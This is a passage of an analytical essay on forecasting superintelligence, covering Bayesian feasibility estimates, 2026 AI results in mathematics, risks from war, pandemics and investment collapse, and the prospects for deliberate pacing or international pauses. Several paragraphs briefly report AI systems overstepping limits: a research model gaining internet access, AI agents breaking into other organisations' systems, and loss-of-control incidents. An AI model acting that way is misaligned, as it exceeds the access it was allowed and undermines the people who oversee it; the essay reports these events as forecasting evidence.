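Nielsen's essay applies this test to both low and high estimates. He argues that giving human-level AI only a 1% chance within 100 years would require a deep insight into human thought that nobody has, and that 99% would also be overconfident. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He puts the range for a reasonable person at 10% to 90%. That range is for AI within a century, and he sets the upper limit partly because civilisation might suffer a major regression first. An estimate of feasibility alone excludes both the deadline and the risk of regression, so it can reasonably be higher than 90%.

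### Learning from failure so far

People have worked on AI for about seventy years without building superintelligence. This is some evidence that they can't, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability of feasibility before considering the failure. Let S be the chance that a feasible project would still be unfinished today. An impossible project is certain to be unfinished, so the total probability of seeing no superintelligence is pS + (1 − p). The share of it that comes from feasible projects is

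P(feasible | unfinished) = pS / (pS + 1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and S = 0.6, the result is 0.54 / 0.64, or about 0.84. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, superintelligence is feasible in 900, and in 540 of those it has not been built yet. It has also not been built in the 100 worlds where it is impossible, so it is feasible in 540 of the 640 worlds that don't have it, or about 84%.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through the same calculation for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has dropped to 67%, and after seven it is 33%. Over those seven drawers, the chance that it is in the *next* drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Similarly, a long run of failed attempts to build superintelligence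 can make a forecaster less sure that it is possible but more hopeful about the coming year.

The result depends almost entirely on S, which depends on when the forecaster expected success. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a forum discussion, applies the formula to AI with p = 0.9 and several timetables starting in 2000. The table uses the discussion's formulas to show the probability that AI is possible if none has appeared by a given year.

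| Timetable, if AI is possible | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2080 | By 2099 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time from 2000 to 2100 | 86% | 82% | 64% | 8% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0.0004% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 17 years | 89% | 82% | 26% | 2% |
| Same chance every year, 50 years on average | 83% | 77% | 65% | 55% |
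| Five steps in a row, 50 years in total on average | 88% | 80% | 47% | 22% |

Belief that superintelligence can be built falls slowly at first under every timetable. By 2080 it ranges from 65% to 1%, and the forecaster who was most certain about the date has the lowest figure. A missed date is strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who had good reason to trust the date, though people who mock old predictions of AI usually treat every missed date as strong evidence.

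The formula also treats the timetable as known, though it never is. The statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000. Suppose an admirer had put feasibility at 0.9 and was 90% sure that a feasible machine would meet Good's date. With no such machine by 2000, S would be 0.1 and the admirer's belief in feasibility would have fallen to 47%. Most people would instead decide that Good had been too optimistic, which is mathematically justified if they had any doubt about the timetable to begin with. Suppose the admirer had instead given equal weight to Good's timetable and to a slow one with a 90% chance of missing 2000. S would then be 0.5, and feasibility would fall only to 82%. The slow timetable's share of the feasible cases would rise from 50% to 90%, so the admirer would mostly be revising the estimate of completion.

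### Partial successes and the mathematics of 2026

The formula treats seventy years of research only as a failure to build superintelligence, although researchers have had many partial successes. These successes raise the estimate if they are more likely when superintelligence is feasible than when it isn't. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying by S = 0.6 gives 5.4 to 1, the same 84% as before. If some partial success is three times as likely when superintelligence is feasible, the odds become 16.2 to 1, or 94%. Any ratio above 1/S, here about 1.7, more than offsets the reduction for superintelligence not having been built yet.

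The most striking partial successes so far came from mathematics in 2026. In May an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released more than 700 further results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

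The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an invalid proof.

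Few people expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes Riemann's, would be solved by the end of the year. Errors of that size are mainly evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and so about whether superintelligence would be finished in time.

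The proof is evidence against the doubts that machines can do more than rearrange what people already know and that there is much room above the best humans. If either doubt were right, AI should have failed to help with this problem. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized it partly because a solution seemed to need "a new type of mathematics" or an unexpected connection between fields. The proof also weakens the inference from Gödel's theorem or Penrose's physics that computers would always trail the best mathematicians, though it refutes neither the theorem nor the physics. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits Alpöge's "judicious and patient prompting" as well as the model, which slightly complicates the comparison between computers and mathematicians.

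The episode also shows that a single failed attempt proves little. In August, Anthropic had described a new result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function, the object that the hypothesis is about. The result was a by-product of a request that Claude couldn't fulfil, and the hypothesis remained open until it was proved three months later.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. AI may still fail at tasks that people find easier, because what people find difficult is a poor guide to what is difficult for machines, as pocket calculators showed long ago. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

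Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check the answer, so a developer can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that pass. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. That covers many tasks but excludes much of the work of diplomats and company directors, whose decisions take years to show results and can't be rerun. Even in mathematics, checking is only part of the work. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding, which 17 million lines of code do not. One can reject their definition of proof and still agree that explaining is a cognitive task a superintelligent system would have to be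 good at.

A rough calculation shows how far results in mathematics can move the estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% for feasibility and divides the other 10% between two possible obstacles: 4% that machines can't surpass people at original reasoning, and 6% that they can't surpass people where nobody can quickly check the answer. Suppose also that the proofs of 2026 rule out the first obstacle and are equally likely whether or not the second is real. Feasibility then rises to 0.90 / 0.96, or about 94%. Another 700 theorems would leave it there, because they too would be equally likely either way. To go higher, she would need to see AI outperform the best people at work with slow and ambiguous feedback, such as running a company for several years.

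## Estimating the risk that war, disease or economic collapse stops the work

Even if people can build superintelligence, something may stop them before they finish. Governments or companies might slow AI on purpose, but that depends on politics and needs a separate estimate. Wars, pandemics and depressions mostly happen for reasons unrelated to AI, and enough have occurred for a forecaster to base an estimate on past cases.

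### From a base rate to a probability

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in the past.
2. Turn it into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.
3. Extend the hazard rate to the deadline.
4. Multiply by the chance that the shock would push completion past the deadline.

Take severe pandemics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite research on past epidemics that implies a risk of about 1% a year for a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza. With a hazard rate of h, the chance of at least one such event in n years is

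P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If the risk that war, disease or economic collapse stops the work is 1% a year, the cumulative risk is 3.9% over the four years to the end of 2030 and 15.7% over the 17 years to the end of 2043.

Forecasts often cover several years, so the forecaster has to calculate the annual hazard rate from them. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave a median 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. That implies a 0.86 chance of avoiding such a conflict for five years. The fifth root of 0.86 is about 0.97, so the hazard rate is about 3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of such a conflict within 15 years would be 36%.

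Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mistakenly list a 66.8% chance of a COVID-like pandemic within 20 years, based on a risk of about 2% a year. That figure is the chance of no such pandemic (0.98^20), and the chance of at least one is 33%. The error doesn't affect their final estimate, which relies on the rarer 1918-scale pandemic.

The fourth step needs a timetable for the work. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2030, and without interruption developers would be equally likely to finish in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030. If a war at the start of 2029 delays unfinished work by one year, they miss the deadline only if they were due to finish in 2030, a 25% chance. A two-year delay raises this to 50%, because they would also miss it if they were due to finish in 2029. If they were certain to finish in 2030, either delay would make them miss the deadline. A nearer deadline leaves fewer years in which a war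 could start, but also less time to recover from one.

### Where the 2023 figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding derailment at 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depressions.

The forecast counts the Great Depression as the only depression that clearly slowed technology. US patent applications fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such depression in about 200 years is 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years. The forecast assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, so it puts the chance of that delay at 5%.

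One depression in 200 years is weak evidence of the annual rate. If the true rate were 0.1% a year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one depression in 200 years. If it were 2%, there would be a 9% chance of no more than one. Neither rate is unreasonable, so the chance of a depression over four years could be anywhere from 0.4% to 8%. The 50% is also a guess, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that people invented a lot during the 1930s.

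They estimate a 5% chance that a natural pandemic delays AGI past 2043, and a 5% chance that an engineered one does. They put the chance of a 1918-scale natural pandemic by 2043 at 18%, so they implicitly assume that just over a quarter of such pandemics would cause that delay. That seems reasonable, since vaccines might arrive quickly and much AI research can be done remotely. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

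The estimate for engineered pandemics is less well supported. One of its inputs is the philosopher Toby Ord's 3% chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction or something comparable within a century, which is about 0.6% over 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, without offering evidence, that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone. This gives about 6%, the top of their range. The bottom, about 2%, comes from two other forecasts. They settle on 5% after considering whether to halve the range, because some pandemics would come too late to matter, or double it, because AI may make pathogens easier to design.

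War accounts for most of the total loss. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collect estimates of 36–71% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan over 15 years and 20–45% for a global war by 2043. The 71% comes from polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted a conflict in the coming year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat that share as a yearly probability, which is a mistake because if every expert thought the chance was 8%, none of them would predict a war.

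They lean towards lower figures, about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for global war. They then adjust "substantially upward" because AI progress would be destabilising, and reach 40% for any severe war. But 30% and 10% already combine to between 30% and 40%, depending on how much they overlap, so the adjustment adds at most ten points. They give a 75% chance that such a war delays AGI beyond 2042, which produces the 30% loss (0.4 × 0.75).

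The table applies their rates to periods starting at the end of 2026, keeping their chances of a sufficient delay.

| Shock | Chance per year | Chance that it delays AGI enough | Loss by end of 2030 | Loss by end of 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 2.5% | 75% | 7% | 26% |
| Natural pandemic, 1918 scale | 1% | 28% | 1% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.3% | Already included | 1% | 4% |
| Depression | 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 4% |
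| **Chance of avoiding them all** | | | **90%** | **65%** |

The same beliefs about the world therefore reduce a 2030 forecast by 10% of its value and a 2043 forecast by 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came within 20 years, it would come near the end of that period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of derailment risk.

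Multiplying the rows works only if each shock is counted once. A war over Taiwan would probably also cause a depression. Vision of Humanity, a site that publishes work by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts the global cost of a full-scale conflict at $10 trillion and of a blockade at $2.7 trillion. A forecaster who has already counted the war should use the chance of a depression without a war.

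### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A constant hazard rate fits Taiwan poorly because the danger depends on particular dates. US officials long treated 2027 as the year by which China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted his military ready to take the island. They now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption purges have set back the Chinese military, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling party wins again, one official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty". US diplomat Michael DeSombre made a similar case about the near term in Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026), though a diplomat has reasons to reassure investors regardless of his own view.

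Forecasts on prediction sites have been more pessimistic. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, reports that the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the 22% a bit high and bet against it. On Metaculus, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) stood at 10% for 2028 in November 2025. The forecast on a companion question was a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030, though only 90 people had answered it. A blockade could also cut off the chip supply, so a forecaster who counts only invasions may miss much of the risk.

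The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on. It is building plants in Arizona, where the first is increasing production and the second and third were due to receive equipment in late 2026 and September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). But a finished chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to memory and other chips, and TSMC does almost all of that too (CNA, *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵*, 2026). Nvidia's next AI platform relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. Sherry Hsiao doubts that the American plants will make a meaningful difference soon enough (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*).

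Losing Taiwan's chips would slow the work but probably not stop it, because existing data centres would keep running. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and another that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

Suppose a war stopped the growth of training computation, which has been about 4.5-fold a year, while algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Progress would continue at roughly two-fifths of its former speed, so a two-year freeze would delay the work by about 14 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or shorter, because companies could move chips from serving customers to training.

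War might even speed the work up. The same essay suggests that leaders who had paid little attention to AGI could start secret state projects like the Manhattan Project, though it also raises the possibility of attacks on chip plants and data centres. A government can seize chips and draft engineers, but it can't quickly replace TSMC. An early war therefore seems likely to delay superintelligence, while one that begins once the necessary chips are in place might bring it forward.

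For a deadline at the end of 2030, one could put the chance of invasion at 1% in 2027 and 4% in each of the next three years, or 12% in total, and the chance of a serious blockade without an invasion at 15%. If 60% of the invasions and 20% of the blockades caused the work to miss the deadline, the chance of missing it for either reason would be about 10%. These inputs are judgements, and someone who trusts the Metaculus blockade figure would estimate a higher risk.

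*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts did not mention a Taiwan conflict. Adding a war factor to those forecasts is therefore more likely to add a missing risk than to count the same risk twice.

### A collapse of AI investment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a factor for depressions but none for a bust confined to AI, which is more likely than a depression. AI funding has collapsed twice before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Two collapses in 70 years give a hazard rate of 2.9% a year, or an 11% chance of another by the end of 2030. Those collapses mostly affected government grants and small companies, so they are only a loose guide to a boom financed by bond markets.

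Several signs in late 2026 point to a higher figure. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that borrowers worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September. In October, some bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, briefly yielded about 16%, and OpenAI cut the target for its new funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Yicai's *美国AI投资热潮下的“内贷危机”* (2026) describes both events and cites research by the Bank for International Settlements on how AI companies fund one another. In the bank's 2021–2025 sample, American companies in the AI supply chain got 55% of their investment from other companies in the chain, so one failure could cut off funding to several companies at once. Schmedders (2026) warns in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that the damage might also reach lenders.

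Economists at the consultancy Capital Economics are less worried. They estimate that an AI pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, and they expect projects already under way to continue if demand holds up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. Demand is real. Yicai reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so customers nearly covered its operating costs. The data centres would also survive a bust, and whoever bought them cheaply could keep using them.

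Capital Economics also forecasts that AI investment will fall in 2028. A forecaster who expects this should include it in the completion factor, when estimating how fast the work goes, and count only a much sharper fall as an interruption. If such a collapse has a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and a one-in-five chance of causing a miss if it does, the chance of a miss from this cause is 5%. If the chance of a miss is 10% from war, 2% from pandemics and 5% from economic shocks of every kind, the chance that none of them causes a miss is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 84%.

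### Shocks that AI progress makes more likely

Base rates come from a time when superintelligence was not expected soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how Russia or China would react if an American company were visibly close to AGI and waiting might mean losing their export markets and military standing. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is unclear whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, but if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was near a breakthrough and that they were falling behind, they could look for ways to slow it down.

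Taiwan would be an obvious place to do so, though China's claim to the island long predates the AI race. Hsiao notes that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, and takes this as a sign that Beijing does not want Taiwan for its chips. But the less China depends on TSMC, the less it would lose if a war destroyed TSMC's plants.

The risk from disease is harder to estimate because AI can help people design both pathogens and vaccines. However, an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a vaccine still takes time to test, manufacture and distribute.

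How long the work takes can matter more than even a large increase in the yearly risk. Suppose the yearly risk of war is 3% while superintelligence seems distant and 6% once it seems close. If developers need 15 years at the lower rate, the chance of war before they finish is 37%, compared with 17% if they need only three years at the higher rate.

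## Estimating the chance of a deliberate slowdown or halt

Forecasters can use history to get a rough base rate for wars and depressions, but it gives them almost no help with deliberate slowdowns or halts, because nearly all the pauses and proposals that could serve as past cases date from 2026. They have to judge who could slow the work, whether those actors want to, and whether a rival would overtake them if they did.

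### What each kind of slowdown needs

A pause at one company delays superintelligence only if that company would have finished first, and then at most until the next one finishes. Suppose the leader would finish in January 2030 and its closest rival in May. If the leader stops for a year, superintelligence arrives in May, four months later than it otherwise would have.

If the leading country halts, the delay could be longer than its lead, because followers learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. Once the leader halts, there is less and less to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took both durations from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the rest of the model to them, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't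 measure it.

The table shows roughly what would have to happen for each length of delay.

| Who acts | A month | A year | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, voluntarily | The leader stops for a month or more, and no rival is close behind | Every company within about a year of the leader keeps to a standard that outsiders can check | Every company holds back for good, including ones that do not exist yet |
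| The US government | An order that restricts training as well as release | Lasting political support, and either a long lead over China or similar restraint there | Similar laws in every country that could build superintelligence |
| Several governments | A short joint pause, hardly worth the trouble of negotiating | A deal between the United States and China, with inspections | All capable countries join, and inspectors can still catch cheats as chips and algorithms improve |

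A voluntary slowdown gets harder as it gets longer, because more companies have to take part. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what this would require. Companies would have to agree on what counts as pacing, which could be a limit on what models can do or on the computing power used for research. Someone, perhaps evaluators with access to each company's internal models and records, would then have to check that they complied. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind any company that refused to join. In September 2026 the industry had barely started on the first of these tasks.

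The most detailed international proposal is the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and companies could train models only in audited data centres. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's designers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

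Other campaigners want a ban with no end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support (discussed in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

### The Swift Centre panel

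In December 2026, Oscar published probability estimates for these possibilities. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder concerned with AI risk, had commissioned them from a panel of expert forecasters from the Swift Centre. The panel estimated the chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by at least one, six, 12 and 24 months, both for pacing imposed by the US government and for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures. They gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more.

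Forecasters thought a month's delay would be fairly easy to reach. Some believed that companies' existing safety measures might already have caused one, though nobody knows how much delay those measures have added in total. The forecasters disagreed much more about whether the US government would impose a month's delay. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%, so the average of about 45% matches no one's forecast.

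The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. If it arrives in 2027, Congress has very little time to pass a law, while arrival in 2032 allows for several sessions of Congress and a new president. Oscar expects this extra time to matter more than the fear caused by rapid progress, which could make governments keener to act. A reader who borrows one of these figures should therefore take it from the group whose timeline is closer to their own.

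The panel also compared state and federal governments. States seem more likely to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. The federal government could do much more, but only if the president supported it or two-thirds of each chamber of Congress voted to override him. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and his term ends in January 2029. The chance of federal action by the end of 2030 could therefore be much higher than by the end of 2028, a jump that a constant yearly hazard rate would not capture.

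Long delays depend more on China. The forecasters disagreed about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about how likely the two countries are to make a deal. These disagreements explain much of the spread in their forecasts beyond the first year. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying these by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

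Both ends of that range are plausible, depending on how the first year's delay came about. If the United States paused alone and used up its lead, a second year would mean letting China go ahead, so 17% might even be too high. If the delay came from a deal with China, the hardest part would already be done, and a second year would be much easier to get. A forecaster could narrow the range by first estimating which of these routes to a one-year delay is more likely.

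Several forecasters thought a long slowdown would need government intervention, because voluntary coordination is difficult among more than one or two companies. They thought intervention was more likely after a "warning shot", an AI-caused catastrophe short of the worst outcome. Oscar adds that the panel may have underrated short pauses, which could give politicians time to prepare longer ones.

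Oscar advises against deferring completely to the panel. Generalist forecasters usually do well on near-term questions, but this one is unusually hard to score. If TED-AI arrives in 2030, nobody can observe when it would have arrived without pacing, so the forecasters may never find out how well they did.

The panel's question was also about TED-AI rather than superintelligence. A pause that begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, as in Plan A, would not delay TED-AI, but it would delay superintelligence by years. The arrival of TED-AI might itself persuade governments to act. So 19% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that pacing delays superintelligence by a year or more.

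### What slowed in 2026, and what people only talked about

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had already paused part of its work before Axios published *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) in early September. These pauses interrupted development, but the September one lasted only 11 days and applied only to OpenAI.

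Anthropic's delay is longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off training. According to Parekh, Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

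A six-week delay removes only a small part of the progress a company makes in a year. If Anthropic moves at twice its historical rate, as METR estimated, it would make 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate in 12 months. If the delay stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 21 months' worth. But the delay affects only pretraining, and researchers can use the time to improve existing models or prepare a better training run.

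A forecaster also cannot add the companies' pauses together, because one company can continue while another is paused. Anthropic could continue when OpenAI was stopped in September, as OpenAI can while Anthropic delays pretraining. The delay to the first TED-AI may therefore be much shorter than the sum of the pauses, and there might be no delay if the first company to build it never paused.

The US government also intervened, but in the release of models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. These cases show that the government can act against particular models within weeks, without waiting for a new law. But delaying superintelligence would require the government to stop a company from training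 a stronger model in private, and neither case shows that it would do so.

Most of the year's other events changed only what people say. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which they say the world lacks. They did not ask anyone to slow down, but their request is relevant to a forecast because a government that wanted a long slowdown would need those tools.

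In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

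President Trump rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer note that China probably has geopolitical reasons for this response and may change its position if its own companies see evidence of catastrophic risk.

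*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. The proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

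Suppose developers need four more generations of models to reach superintelligence, and each model has to wait before it can help build the next. Four waits of 14 days would add up to eight weeks, and four waits of 60 to 90 days to between eight months and a year. These are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Still, a law with the longer waits that covered every leading company might cause a delay close to the panel's one-year threshold without anyone ordering a halt.

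*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority combines people who want slightly slower progress with people who want none, and the two groups would support very different policies. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. The two surveys' questions are too different for the results to establish a trend.

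Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one will happen. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But Roussel and colleagues cite polling from 2023 in which about 60% supported a six-month pause, and the leading companies didn't pause then. If majorities of this size can exist for years without a slowdown, another poll with similar results should barely change a forecast.

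The security incidents of 2026 are more informative. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, and company leaders began calling for pacing soon afterwards. The incidents may have contributed to some voluntary restraint, but they did not change the president's mind. A warning shot would therefore probably have to be considerably worse to bring about federal pacing.

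### Whether competition defeats a slowdown

If the United States stops and China continues, the United States loses its lead, and perhaps much of its power. If China stops, the United States can gain an advantage by continuing. Each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced. When American companies asked for restraint in September, the US Treasury responded that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

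Sceptics have some evidence. In September 2025, about a month before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba presented a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Within a country, a single major developer that refuses to slow down can also undo much of the effect of everyone else's restraint. Some supporters of pacing partly agree. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who signed the employees' letter, commented that it "works only if it is done internationally". One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

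Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that racing isn't always in a country's self-interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which lowers both countries' payoffs by C. If the winner paused, this risk is zero. The result depends on the value of C, which nobody knows.

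Take two equally capable countries, with the paper's lower setting for how much chance affects who wins. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The payoff from racing is therefore

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. Above that value, a country that expects its rival to pause should also pause, out of self-interest alone. It has less reason to pause if it expects its rival to race, because it would probably lose the race and might suffer the catastrophe anyway. Under the paper's formula for this case, the threshold is about 8.9.

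C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race. Both countries race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they pause if each trusts the other to do so and race otherwise. Because the catastrophe could be human extinction, many people would put C well above 1.6. The obstacle to a pause would then be mostly distrust, which diplomacy and inspections can reduce.

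If one country has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause whenever C is above about 1, even if the other country races. But the country that is behind should keep racing unless C is above about 3.7, because a paused leader gives it a rare chance to overtake. An American lead may therefore not make a joint pause easier. Making victory less valuable relative to losing safely helps more. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for a joint pause between equal countries falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

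The model makes pausing look better than it might be in practice, because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that neither country can cheat in secret. It also treats each country as one decision-maker, although the paper acknowledges that elections and domestic rivalries complicate this. The model shows that competition alone doesn't make a moratorium irrational, but it doesn't estimate how likely governments are to agree to one.

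A government also has to believe in the danger before it can act on it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments increasingly do. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, gives their argument better support. It found that 61% thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed the limit at which they would stop pushing to maintain US leadership. They answered before the year's loss-of-control incidents. If the people who advise presidents hold this view, the claim that governments will always put winning first is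 less convincing.

Even a deal that suits both sides might not last. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need fewer than six. The leader would have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries would have to spend more on monitoring.

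In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but any pause that lets chips accumulate would have this problem. Limiting chip production as well as use should help, though rivals would have to negotiate and inspect that too.

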